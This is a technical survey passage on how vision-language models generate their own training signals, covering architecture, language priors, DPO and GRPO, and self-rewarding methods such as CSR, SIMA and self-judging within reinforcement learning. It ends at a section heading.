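# Self-generated training signals for vision-language models: reward design and prompting

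## Vision-language models and the signals they can make for themselves

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts and documents, and work through problems with diagrams. Developers have trained them mostly on material from outside the model: captions from the web, questions with gold answers (correct answers, usually from a human-made dataset), and human judgements about which of two answers is better. This material is expensive, especially for questions that take several steps of reasoning about a picture, while unlabelled images are plentiful. Researchers have therefore begun to let VLMs supply part of their own training signal. A self-generated signal is training data or a reward that comes from the model being trained or from a copy of it. A reward is a number attached to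 an answer, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely.

The approach began with text-only language models. Images add a new difficulty, because a model can often answer a question about a picture correctly from the wording alone. A self-generated signal may then reward the model for ignoring the picture.

### How a picture reaches the language model

Most VLMs have three parts. An image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns them into vectors (lists of numbers). A connector, usually a very small network, converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted vectors together with the user's text and writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

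LLaVA, an open model described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), is one of the simplest versions of this design. Its encoder is CLIP, a network trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. A single matrix $W$ converts the CLIP features $Z_v$ into visual tokens $H_v = W Z_v$, which have as many dimensions as the model's word vectors, so the language model can process them as extra tokens. The Qwen family, the starting point for much recent self-training work, keeps this layout. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder of the SigLIP-2 type, which like CLIP learned from matching images with text, and a two-layer connector that merges each two-by-two block of patch features into one token. Extra links carry features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. *Counting Circuits* (2026) reports that the older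 Qwen2.5-VL also merges patches in groups of four.

The order of training matters as much as the layout. The language model is first trained on an enormous amount of text, before it receives any images. The Qwen Team then froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and text recognition. After that, they trained all three parts together on about a trillion tokens.

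The encoder can also lose visual detail. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) argues that CLIP and SigLIP encoders keep high-level meaning but discard texture, local geometry and fine spatial structure. If so, rewarding the final answer cannot recover lost details unless training also updates the encoder, and a judge made from the same model would lack the same details because it uses the same encoder output.

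Some recent systems depart from the three-part design. Kimi K3's encoder is trained from scratch along with the language model. Other systems have no encoder and feed the patches almost directly into the language model; *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) lists Gemma 4 12B Unified and Inkling among them. To test what the encoder contributes, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, trained every variant from scratch on the same data with equal total compute. An encoder trained jointly with the language model did as well as a pretrained one. Models without an encoder did worse on visual questions. Adding the encoder's 0.4 billion parameters to the language model still left a gap, which was widest on charts and text recognition. The self-training methods compared at the end of this section all start from models with an encoder.

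### Why the answer can come from the words alone

A language prior is what a model expects from the words alone, before it sees the image. For example, if a model is asked about the colour of a banana without a picture, "yellow" is a good answer. Because the prior is so often right, it can lead the model to hallucinate, which means making a statement about an image that the image does not support, such as answering "yellow" when the banana in the photograph is green.

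Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, put this in mathematical form. Call the image $V$, the question $Q$ and the answer $A$. The usual training loss is the average of minus the log probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The best model that uses the image can bring this loss down to $H(A \mid Q, V)$, the uncertainty about the answer that remains once question and image are both known. The best model that ignores the image reaches $H(A \mid Q)$, the uncertainty that remains given the question alone. The gap between them is

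$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q),$$

the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose that the banana is yellow 95 times in 100 and green otherwise, and that the picture always settles the matter. Ignoring the picture then costs about 0.29 bits per question, against a full bit if the two colours were equally common. As questions become more predictable the gap goes to zero, and the loss can no longer tell a model that uses the image from one that does not. More data of the same kind does not help. Ahmed and colleagues add that the heavily pretrained language part starts close to its optimum, so that little pressure remains to improve the visual part.

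For 46% of the real questions that Ahmed and colleagues assembled across ten domains, from chest X-rays to scanned documents, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image. This count is lenient because only one of the five models had to be right. Adding the image raised accuracy by about 1 to 77 percentage points, depending on the domain, so an average over a mixed benchmark can hide a domain where the image hardly matters.

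Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested four leading models of the time on six widely used benchmarks without showing them the images. The models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy. The researchers also trained a text-only model of three billion parameters on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On the held-out test, it outscored every frontier VLM they tried and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This second result is more worrying for training, because it is direct evidence that ordinary optimisation can produce a model that answers correctly without using images. They also found that accuracy dropped when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a guess. A filter that asks a model to guess in order to find questions answerable without the image will therefore miss some.

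Asadi and colleagues use the word "mirage" only when a model describes an image nobody supplied, not when it adds false details to a real one. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) measured mirage rates of 57.3–75.0% across 14 VLMs, counting confident answers given without relevant visual evidence. These rates apply to missing or wrong images and do not measure how often a model follows its prior over the evidence in the right image.

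The evidence for that case is thinner. *FADE* (2026) traces which parts of a VLM push its prediction toward the correct answer. The attention blocks, which move information between tokens, pushed toward the correct answer both when the model answered correctly (+1.2 on the paper's scale) and when it hallucinated (+0.8). The feed-forward blocks in layers 16 to 22, which process each token separately, contributed +8.4 when the model was correct and −3.5 when it hallucinated. On this account, the model had the visual evidence, but its language prior overrode it. The sample was 50 answers, only ten of them wrong, so the result supports this mechanism but doesn't show how general it is.

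Training on final answers can make the imbalance worse. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Vision-SR1* that rewarding only the final answer leaves the model's description of the image unsupervised, so a correct answer earns the full reward even if the description is false. They call the result a language shortcut.

### Self-made data, self-made rewards and distillation

A model can produce both data and rewards for its own training. The data can be questions about images, answers to imitate, or preference pairs (two answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better). The rewards can be scores from a judge (a model prompted to grade an answer or choose the better of two), counts of how many sampled answers agree, or yes-or-no checks of single claims. A model that can generate images could also make its own, but most of this work uses images from existing collections.

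When a model imitates a false answer, the false content becomes part of its training data. A mistaken reward instead changes which of the model's existing answers become more frequent, so it can strengthen a bad habit but can hardly introduce an answer that the model never samples.

Many methods turn self-generated data into rewards, or rewards into data. *VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has a VLM write questions about unlabelled images and sample several answers to each. The most frequent answer becomes a pseudo-label, an answer that training treats as correct. Each later answer then earns a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not. *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2024) turns rewards into data by scoring answers first, then using the best and worst to form a preference pair.

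In distillation, by contrast, a stronger model supplies the data or the rewards. For example, GPT-4 wrote many of the instruction-and-response pairs used to train LLaVA (*From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026). *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), defines self-improvement by whether the loop runs without continuous human supervision, and explicitly allows teacher models in the loop. Under that definition, an automated loop with GPT-4 as the grader would count as self-improvement, but it would still be distillation, because the grades carry a stronger model's judgement into a weaker one.

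There are reasons besides cost to do without the teacher. Zhou and colleagues argue that preference pairs from another model don't reflect what the target model tends to write, which makes the better answer too easy to identify and the pair less useful. Li and colleagues note that distilled labels carry over the teacher's biases, and that fixed labels become outdated as the model changes. The argument for keeping a teacher is that its blind spots differ from the student's, so it can catch errors the student would miss when grading itself.

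### Starting points in text

Earlier text-only methods differ in how much of the training process they leave to the model. In Self-Instruct (2022), a language model wrote new instructions and responses from a small set of human-written examples, and the researchers then trained it on them. STaR (2022) is the best-known example of self-training on correct reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning for problems with supplied answers and is trained on the attempts that reach those answers. In work on AI feedback, a language model replaces the human judge in labeling which answers are better, and people contribute only a written rubric. Self-Rewarding Language Models (2024) used one model to both write and grade responses. R-Zero and Absolute Zero use self-play, in which a questioner proposes tasks near the limit of what the current model can do and a solver attempts them.

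These ideas are hard to apply to images. Zhou and colleagues observe that a VLM favors text over the image both when it writes answers and when it ranks them, so the ranking may confirm the error. Xu, Miao and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about questions in *RISE*. A text-only questioner only has to compose a task, while a VLM must also interpret the image correctly and ask something that can be answered from it. They found that without controls, the questions drifted toward ones only loosely tied to the image and toward a few easy types, such as counting.

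### Direct preference optimization

Whatever the source of the signal, most methods feed it into one of two training procedures. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the usual choice for preference pairs. Earlier practice fitted a separate reward model to the pairs and then ran reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate model is unnecessary. They start from the common assumption that the chance of one answer being preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. They then express each reward through the probabilities of the model that would be optimal for it. This brings in a term that is very hard to compute, but the term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss that one can compute directly:

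$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, which for a VLM means the image together with the question. The preferred answer is $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"), and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset. The model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives answer $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The reference model, normally a frozen copy from before training, gives it the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The difference of their logarithms, $\Delta(y)$, measures how far training has raised or lowered the log probability of an answer. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps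 any number to a value between 0 and 1.

At the start the two models are identical, so $\Delta$ is zero for every answer and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0)$, or about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 5, the difference between the two $\Delta$ values is 10 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(1)$, or about 0.31. Because the loss depends only on this difference, it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, provided the log probability of the rejected answer falls by more.

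Each update raises the probability of $y_w$, lowers that of $y_l$, and gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks opposite to their labels. This focuses training on the model's mistakes when the labels are reliable. But the loss doesn't test whether $y_w$ is true of the image. If a self-generated label is wrong and the model already leans toward the better answer, the pair gets more weight and the update pushes the model harder toward the worse answer.

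Many self-training methods repeat the procedure in rounds. In each round, Zhou and colleagues use the model from the previous one as the reference.

### Group relative policy optimization

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) works with rewards instead of pairs. It is a form of reinforcement learning: the model samples answers, each answer receives a reward, and training shifts probability toward the answers that did well. "Well" needs a point of comparison. The older standard method, PPO, trains a second network of about the same size to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where GRPO first appeared, drops that network and samples a group of answers to the same question, so that the group's own average becomes the yardstick. A sampled answer goes by the name of rollout. The advantage of rollout $i$ is

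$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, mean is the group's average reward and std its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Most implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. A positive advantage makes every token of that rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

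Two mechanisms keep the updates small. The first clips the ratio between each token's probability under the new weights and its probability under the weights that produced the rollout, so that moving the ratio far from 1 does not improve the objective. The second is a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 rollouts and took rewards from a trained reward model. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. Self-training methods use the same algorithm but get the reward $r_i$ from a different source.

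If two of eight rollouts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. Methods that generate their own questions are therefore carefully designed to avoid questions the model always or never solves.

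If the six wrong rollouts all give the same answer and a majority vote (the most frequent sampled answer) supplies the label, each of the six gets an advantage of +0.58 and each of the two correct ones gets −1.73. GRPO cannot detect the error because it uses only how the rewards compare within the group.

### What "self-generated" leaves outside

Methods called "self-rewarding" or "self-evolving" still use outside help, though the amount varies considerably. The table lists the outside help each method uses during self-training. It covers the methods already introduced and adds VQS, from *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (Heakl, Choi and colleagues, 2026). In VQS, the model turns each image into a parse, a structured record such as a list of objects or a table of chart values. Fixed programs then compute questions and answers from the parse.

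| Method | Images | Questions | Gold answers | Separate image-text scorer | Hand-written templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated Self-Rewarding (Zhou and colleagues) | LLaVA150k | LLaVA150k | No | CLIP | No |
| Vision-SR1 (Li and colleagues) | 24 open benchmarks | The same benchmarks | Yes, in both rewards | No | No |
| VisPlay (He and colleagues) | Vision-47K, without its questions and answers | Model writes them | No | No | No |
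| RISE (Xu and colleagues) | Vision-47K, unlabelled | Model writes them, within six fixed skill types | No | No | No |
| VQS (Heakl and colleagues) | An earlier method's training images, without labels | Templates write them, model rephrases | No | No | Yes, plus a record format for each of four image types |

Vision-SR1 depends most on outside answers. In its self-rewarding step, the model describes the image and then tries to answer from its own description, but the attempt succeeds only if it matches a gold answer. The method uses about 47,000 labelled examples. Calibrated Self-Rewarding needs no gold answers and instead uses a separate model, CLIP, to measure how well a sentence fits the image. CLIP is hardly independent of the LLaVA-1.5 models that Zhou and colleagues trained, though, since they also process images with a CLIP encoder.

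VisPlay and RISE come closest to using images alone, but people still chose the images. Vision-47K contains charts, medical images, exams and textbook pages, which lend themselves to questions with definite answers. VQS uses no human labels either, but it relies on 70 families of hand-written question templates, which determine the kinds of reasoning the model is trained on.

None of the columns accounts for help from the base model. VisPlay and RISE start from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen, and VQS starts from Qwen3-VL, whose developers had distilled knowledge into it from stronger models. Part of any gain from self-training may therefore come from abilities the model learned in those earlier stages but did not yet show reliably in its answers.

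## Letting the model grade its own answers about an image

The most direct way to get a reward from a model is to have it grade its own answers. This requires no reference answers, but it can help only if the model recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them. That is doubtful for images, because the model has the same language prior when it grades as when it writes.

### The loop in text

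The best-known version of the loop comes from Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They started from Llama 2 70B, a text-only model, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of good responses and 1,630 examples of grading. The fine-tuned model then went through two rounds of the same five steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts in the style of the human-written ones.
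2. The model in training writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each response three times on a scale from 0 to 5, and the three grades are averaged.
4. The responses with the highest and lowest averages become a preference pair, unless they tie.
5. DPO trains the model on the pairs, and the result starts the next round.

The grading prompt builds the score up point by point:

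- one point if the response is relevant and gives some information;
- a second if it covers a substantial part of the question without settling it;
- a third if it answers the basic elements usefully, even if it reads like a blog post;
- a fourth if it is direct, comprehensive, well organised and written as an AI assistant would write it;
- a fifth if it shows expert knowledge, fits the user's question closely and contains nothing superfluous.

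The model then justifies its total in up to 100 words and states the score.

The wording of the prompt strongly affected how well the model graded. Before any training in grading, the model ranked two responses in the same order as human annotators 65.1% of the time with this additive prompt, but only 26.6% of the time with an older prompt that asked it to choose one of five described levels of quality. Yuan and colleagues think the additive prompt is easier because it splits one judgement into several smaller ones. Training on the grading examples raised agreement to 78.7%, and two rounds of the loop raised it to 81.7% without new grading examples. When the researchers left the grading examples out, the model often broke the required format and mostly gave scores of 4. This left 541 usable pairs for the first round, compared with 3,964 with the examples.

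The loop also improved the responses by the researchers' main measure, how often GPT-4 preferred them to GPT-4 Turbo's. That rate rose from 9.94% to 20.44% over two rounds, but the average response also more than doubled in length, and evaluators tend to rate longer responses higher. The model hardly improved at mathematics and logical reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes the same weakness in earlier self-rewarding methods and has the model grade individual reasoning steps instead.

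None of the five points depends on whether the response is true. This may be acceptable when the user wants advice or a recipe, but a description of a photograph can be relevant, thorough and well organised even if half the objects in it are invented. The prompt is still used for text, as in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), which grades responses on the five-point scale.

### The same loop on images

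Zhou and colleagues tried the loop on LLaVA-1.5 as a baseline for their own method, Calibrated Self-Rewarding (CSR). They expected it to do badly, for reasons that one can set out in four steps:

1. A VLM hallucinates because its answers lean on its language prior.
2. The grader is the same network and has the same prior.
3. The grader will therefore give good grades to plausible statements, whether or not the image supports them.
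4. After training on those grades, the model will overlook the image as much as before, or more.

Zhou and colleagues simplified the original loop in their test. They had LLaVA write two answers to each of about 13,000 image prompts, then prompted it to grade each pair by replying only "response 1" or "response 2", with no five-point scale or written justification. They don't describe training it to grade beforehand. The table shows some of their results alongside those of CSR.

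| Measure | 7B base | 7B self-judge | 7B CSR | 13B base | 13B self-judge | 13B CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR, sentence level (lower is better) | 48.8 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 48.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| CHAIR, object level (lower is better) | 14.9 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 14.1 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| LLaVA-in-the-Wild | 63.4 | 61.2 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 65.6 | 74.7 |
| ScienceQA | 66.8 | 69.6 | 70.7 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 75.1 |
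| GQA | 62.0 | 61.7 | 62.3 | 63.3 | 63.2 | 63.7 |
| POPE | 85.9 | 86.9 | 87.0 | 85.9 | 86.6 | 87.3 |

CHAIR measures invented objects in descriptions of 500 photographs. Its sentence-level score is the percentage of whole descriptions, not sentences, that mention at least one object missing from the photograph. Its object-level score is the percentage of mentioned objects that are missing. LLaVA-in-the-Wild has 60 questions about 24 varied images. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, ScienceQA consists of multiple-choice science questions, and GQA tests reasoning about everyday scenes.

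When the grader had the same prior as the writer, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell by half at 7B, so the strong form of the conclusion is wrong here. The weak point in the argument is step 3, which assumes that the grader makes the same mistakes as the writer. Their tasks differ. The writer has to keep a long description true while conditioning each sentence on the ones before it. The grader reads two finished descriptions of the same picture and only has to notice that one of them contains a chair that isn't there. A bias that raises the scores of both descriptions equally doesn't affect which one it chooses.

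The model may have lowered its CHAIR score simply by mentioning fewer objects. Less detailed answers would also tend to do worse on open questions about varied images, which would fit the drop on LLaVA-in-the-Wild. That benchmark is small enough that a two-point change could be chance, but the 13B model also dropped, by 5.1 points. Zhou and colleagues do not report answer lengths for the plain self-judge. They also did not train on the same pairs with random labels, which would have shown how much the judge's choices contributed.

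The remaining, weaker claim is that self-grading catches some errors about the image but misses others that a better signal would catch. CSR's higher scores are consistent with this, though CSR also generates its candidate answers differently.

### CSR: likelihood plus an image-match score

CSR drops the grading prompt and computes a reward for each sentence as the model writes it. The model proposes several possible next sentences, each ending at a full stop. CSR scores them, continues from both the best and the worst, and repeats this until the answers are complete. Keeping the worst sentences gives the method bad answers to learn from. CSR runs five groups of candidates and penalises groups for resembling each other. It limits each sentence to 74 new tokens because CLIP, the network that supplies the image score, cannot process longer text.

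The reward for a sentence $s$ is a weighted sum:

$$R(s) = \lambda\,R_I(s) + (1-\lambda)\,R_T(s)$$

$$R_T(s) = \prod_{o=1}^{N} P(w_o \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{o-1}), \qquad R_I(s) = \max\big(100\cos(\mathcal{F}_I(x_v), \mathcal{F}_T(s)),\, 0\big)$$

The likelihood score $R_T$ is the probability that the model itself assigns to the sentence. This is the product of the probabilities of its $N$ tokens, $w_1$ to $w_N$, each conditioned on the image and question $x$ and on the tokens before it. The image-match score $R_I$ compares CLIP's vectors for the image, $\mathcal{F}_I(x_v)$, and the sentence, $\mathcal{F}_T(s)$, by their cosine, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.9, so the image-match score gets most of the weight.

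An answer's reward is the sum of its sentences' rewards, and DPO trains the model on pairs of the best and worst answers. Zhou and colleagues ran three rounds with the same images and prompts. Most of the benefit came in the first round, when the 7B model's sentence-level CHAIR score fell from 48.8 to 26.6. It then fell to 23.0 and 21.0 in the next two rounds. Two extra rounds lowered it to 18.3, but most other scores barely changed.

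The likelihood score is highest for the answer the model was already most likely to write. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses training on a closely related reward, the logarithm of the answer's probability. Each round of this training pushes the difference between two answers' log probabilities towards double its current value. If it doubled exactly, an answer four times as likely as its rival would become sixteen times as likely after one round. A model that favours "yellow" over "green" four to one for the banana in the photograph would become more certain of "yellow", whatever colour the banana was. This kind of reward sharpens a model's existing tendencies, which is useful where they are mostly right.

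Zhou and colleagues trained with one score at a time to see what each contributes. They converted twelve benchmark scores to a common scale where higher is better, then averaged them. The row for the prompted self-judge below was calculated the same way from the individual results they report.

| Reward used for training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 66.61 | 68.08 |
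| Likelihood only | 68.46 | 68.12 |
| Image match only | 67.49 | 69.23 |
| Both (CSR) | 72.39 | 71.95 |
| Prompted self-judge | 70.27 | 69.43 |

By the same rule, CSR's own 7B results come to 72.09. That figure also appears in its round-by-round results, so 72.39 is probably a misprint.

With a 7B model, the two scores add 1.85 and 0.88 points when used alone and about 5.5 when used together, which is about twice the sum of the separate gains. This is plausibly because each score makes up for a weakness in the other. CLIP's score doesn't depend on the question, so it can be high for a sentence that matches the image but doesn't answer the question. The likelihood score covers relevance and fluency but is a weak check on whether the answer matches the image.

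The last row is less favorable to CSR. Asking the model which answer is better, with no image-match score, produces two thirds of CSR's gain at 7B and about a third at 13B. However, three quarters of the 7B self-judge's gain comes from the two CHAIR scores, while CSR's gains are spread more widely. Brevity can't explain all of CSR's gains, because the 13B model's descriptions grew from about 90 to 108 on the paper's length measure while fewer of them contained invented objects.

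### How the two scores are scaled

An example shows a problem with the printed formula. Suppose a photograph shows a green banana, and CSR is comparing two ten-token sentences, one calling the banana yellow and the other calling it green. The typical token has probability 0.8 in the yellow sentence and 0.7 in the green one, and the cosines are 0.24 for yellow and 0.25 for green.

| | "Yellow" (false) | "Green" (true) |
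|---|---|---|
| Likelihood score | $0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$ | $0.7^{10} \approx 0.028$ |
| Image-match score | 24 | 25 |
| Reward, as printed | $0.9 \times 24 + 0.1 \times 0.107 \approx 21.61$ | $0.9 \times 25 + 0.1 \times 0.028 \approx 22.50$ |

The true sentence scores higher, but the likelihood score barely affects the result. A probability cannot exceed 1, so this term adds at most 0.1, and a difference of about 0.11 on CLIP's hundred-point scale cancels it. If CSR had used the formula as printed, it would have produced nearly the same pairs as the image match alone, yet their scores differ by more than four points in the ablation. Changing $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.9 would also have made little difference, but in the experiments it lowered the sentence-level CHAIR score from 40.8 to 21.0.

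The rewards that Zhou and colleagues report support the same conclusion. They average about 0.5 for preferred answers and slightly less for rejected ones, while the formula gives more than 20 for a single sentence. Zhou and colleagues must therefore have rescaled the rewards, but neither the method section nor the appendix describes this step.

This detail can change which sentence scores higher. If we drop the factor of 100 and replace the product of probabilities with the typical probability per token, the yellow sentence scores $0.9 \times 0.24 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.296$ and the green one $0.9 \times 0.25 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.295$. The false sentence now scores higher, although the nominal weight on the image is still 0.9. Reproducing CSR therefore requires the scaling as well as $\lambda$.

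### What the theorem assumes

Zhou and colleagues also prove, in a very simplified model, that an image score can improve self-rewarding. Images, questions and answers are continuous vectors. The right answer is a linear function of the image and question plus noise, and the VLM's answers are normally distributed around its own linear function, $V_1 x_v + V_2 x_t$, where $x_v$ is the image and $x_t$ the question. The proof also assumes that data are unlimited, so CLIP recovers the signal behind the image, and that training can reach whatever distribution of answers the reward favours.

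The argument relies mainly on two more assumptions: that the right answer depends far more on the image than on the question, and that the reverse is true of the VLM's answers.

Under these conditions the answer with the highest reward is

$$y_w = V_1 x_v + V_2 x_t + c\,U_1 U_1^{\top} x_v,$$

which is the model's own average answer plus a shift toward the image signal. The matrix $U_1$ links the image to that signal, and $c$ grows with the weight on the image score. If the reward is likelihood alone, $c$ is zero: training concentrates the model on its existing average answer and corrects nothing. Because the model is assumed to underuse the image, some positive $c$ reduces the error. The 13B ablation looks much like this, with a gain of 0.04 points from likelihood alone.

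The theorem shows that a helpful weight exists, but not how large it is or whether 0.9 is close to it. It also treats the self-grade as a likelihood, so it doesn't apply to a model prompted to compare two answers.

The meaning of $\lambda$ changes between the reward formula and the theorem. In the formula, $\lambda$ multiplies the image match, so $\lambda = 1$ means that only the image counts. In the theorem, $\lambda = 1$ means that the image score is left out, and the proof accordingly weights the image term by $1 - \lambda$. Zhou and colleagues therefore prove that adding the image score improves on likelihood alone. A reader who applied the formula's definition would misread the theorem as a claim that adding likelihood improves on the image score alone, which the ablation also supports but the theorem does not prove.

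### Grading prompts that name what to look for

CSR corrects the self-grade with a second network. It takes less compute to keep the model as its own judge and tell it what to check. *Enhancing Visual-Language Modality Alignment in Large Vision Language Models via Self-Improvement* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called SIMA. LLaVA-1.5 writes two answers, one by always taking the most probable token and one by random sampling. It then compares how accurately they describe the objects, the relationships between them, and attributes such as colour. The prompt includes two worked examples and an instruction to give a reason before choosing.

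To measure the effect of the criteria, the researchers ran the judge on the same answers with and without the criteria. They also chose the better answer themselves for 500 pairs. The judge agreed with their choices on 78.2% of the pairs without the criteria and 89.8% with the criteria; GPT-4V, a much stronger model, reached 95.6%. The researchers preferred the second answer in 317 of the 500 pairs, so always choosing the second answer would give a baseline of 63.4% agreement.

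Better judging improved training, but unevenly across benchmarks. The trained model scored 66.1 on LLaVA-in-the-Wild with the criteria and 63.3 without them, compared with 63.4 before training. On Mementos, which tests descriptions of image sequences, the object score rose from 41.55% to 46.08%. The criteria made little difference to sentence-level CHAIR, which fell from 50.8 before training to 41.5 without them and 40.9 with them. So training with the plain prompt already removed most of the invented objects that this kind of training could remove, and the criteria helped with the rest of the answer. This matches Zhou and colleagues' baseline, where CHAIR improved but LLaVA-in-the-Wild did not.

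However, SIMA depends on outside help. The judge's prompt includes the dataset's reference answer, and all three criteria measure how well each response agrees with it. A judge could do most of this by comparing texts, without looking at the image. GPT-4 wrote many of the references, so the method is partly distillation, although Wang and colleagues describe it as free of external models and data because LLaVA had already trained on these references. The 89.8% figure therefore doesn't measure how well LLaVA can check an answer against an image by itself.

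Chen, Yang and colleagues argue in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* that using a stronger model's answers in this way trains the student to give details it cannot perceive, so it learns to guess. SIMA limits this risk by choosing only between answers that LLaVA wrote. When Wang and colleagues instead used the reference as the preferred answer, sentence-level CHAIR improved only to 47.3.

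SIMA also casts some doubt on the size of the effect in the plain self-judge experiment. In both papers, LLaVA-1.5-7B chose the better of two of its own answers and was trained on those choices with DPO. Zhou and colleagues found that sentence-level CHAIR fell by almost 25 points. Wang and colleagues found a fall of about 9 without the criteria, even though their judge could consult a reference. The two teams used different samples of photographs and different training settings, and the result evidently depends a good deal on such differences.

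### A self-judge inside reinforcement learning

More recent work moves the self-judge into GRPO and applies it to mathematics with diagrams, an area where the text-only loop had gained little. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Judge Themselves*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry and other reasoning problems without their gold answers. For each problem the model produces eight rollouts. A frozen copy of the starting model then scores each one from 0 to 1 on three criteria:

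- correctness of the answer, with a weight of 0.5;
- quality of the reasoning, with a weight of 0.3;
- visual grounding, with a weight of 0.2, where a solution that invents visual details scores zero.

The judge writes its analysis before the scores, and a rollout without a single clear final answer gets zero on every criterion. Because the prompt contains no gold answer, "correctness" can only reflect the judge's own assessment of whether the answer is correct.

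The judge does not set the reward alone. Each rollout starts with a reward equal to the share of the eight rollouts that reached the same answer. This is then multiplied by a factor that depends on the judge's score $s$:

$$g(s) = 1 + 0.2\,\sigma(s - 0.95) - 0.2\,\sigma(0.40 - s)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Wu and colleagues wanted a bounded factor so that errors by the judge could not take over training, and with these settings the bounds are very tight. A score of 0 gives a factor of about 0.94 and a score of 1 about 1.03.

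Suppose five rollouts agree on a wrong answer, three reach the right one, and the judge scores all eight accurately. The wrong rollouts each get $0.625 \times 0.94 \approx 0.59$ and the right ones $0.375 \times 1.03 \approx 0.39$, so training still favours the wrong answer. With eight rollouts, the judge can break a tie between two answers, but it can't make a less common answer earn more than a more common one. Visual grounding has even less influence, since a rollout that scores zero on it and full marks on the other two criteria loses only about 2% of its reward.

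On MathVision, a benchmark of math problems with images, the base model scored 25.0%. Training on agreement alone brought it to 25.2%, and training on the judge's scores alone brought it to 27.3%. Training on both brought it to 30.1%, about 15 more correct answers on the 304-problem test than agreement alone. A further change, comparing rollouts within a group without dividing by the standard deviation, raised the score to 30.9%, slightly above the 29.1% from ordinary GRPO with gold answers.

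The effect may be this large because of groups where all eight rollouts agree, though the researchers did not test this. In those groups, only the judge's scores make the rewards differ, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would make these small differences as large as those in other groups.

The method also improved all six other models that Wu and colleagues tried, though for the strongest, Qwen3-VL-8B, the MathVision score rose only from 53.0% to 53.5%. It is harder to tell whether the trained model makes more use of diagrams. MathVerse presents the same problems with different amounts of information in the text and the diagram. Accuracy rose by 3.0 points where the text carries most of the information, by 3.9 on an intermediate version labelled vision-intensive, and by 1.5 where the whole problem is in the image, so there is no steady trend.

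The judge was also only slightly better than agreement at finding correct answers. On a batch of geometry problems before training, the answer with the highest average score from the judge was right 40.2% of the time, compared with 36.3% for the most frequent answer. After training, these figures rose to 50.3% and 48.6%. The two signals also picked the same answer far more often, in 73.8% of cases, up from 41.2%. Part of that increase reflects improvement, but it also means the judge provides less of a check on the most frequent answer.

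Wu and colleagues give an example where self-grading failed to correct a wrong answer. Four points divide the sides of a 9-foot square in the ratio 1:2, and the problem asks for the area of the quadrilateral that joins them. The quadrilateral is a square, and each side is the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 6 feet, so the area is $3^2 + 6^2 = 45$ square feet. The model subtracted 3 from 9, took 6 as the side and answered 36. Most rollouts gave the same answer, and the frozen judge gave the reasoning a fairly high score. After training, the model still answered 36.

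## Answer pairs made good or bad on purpose

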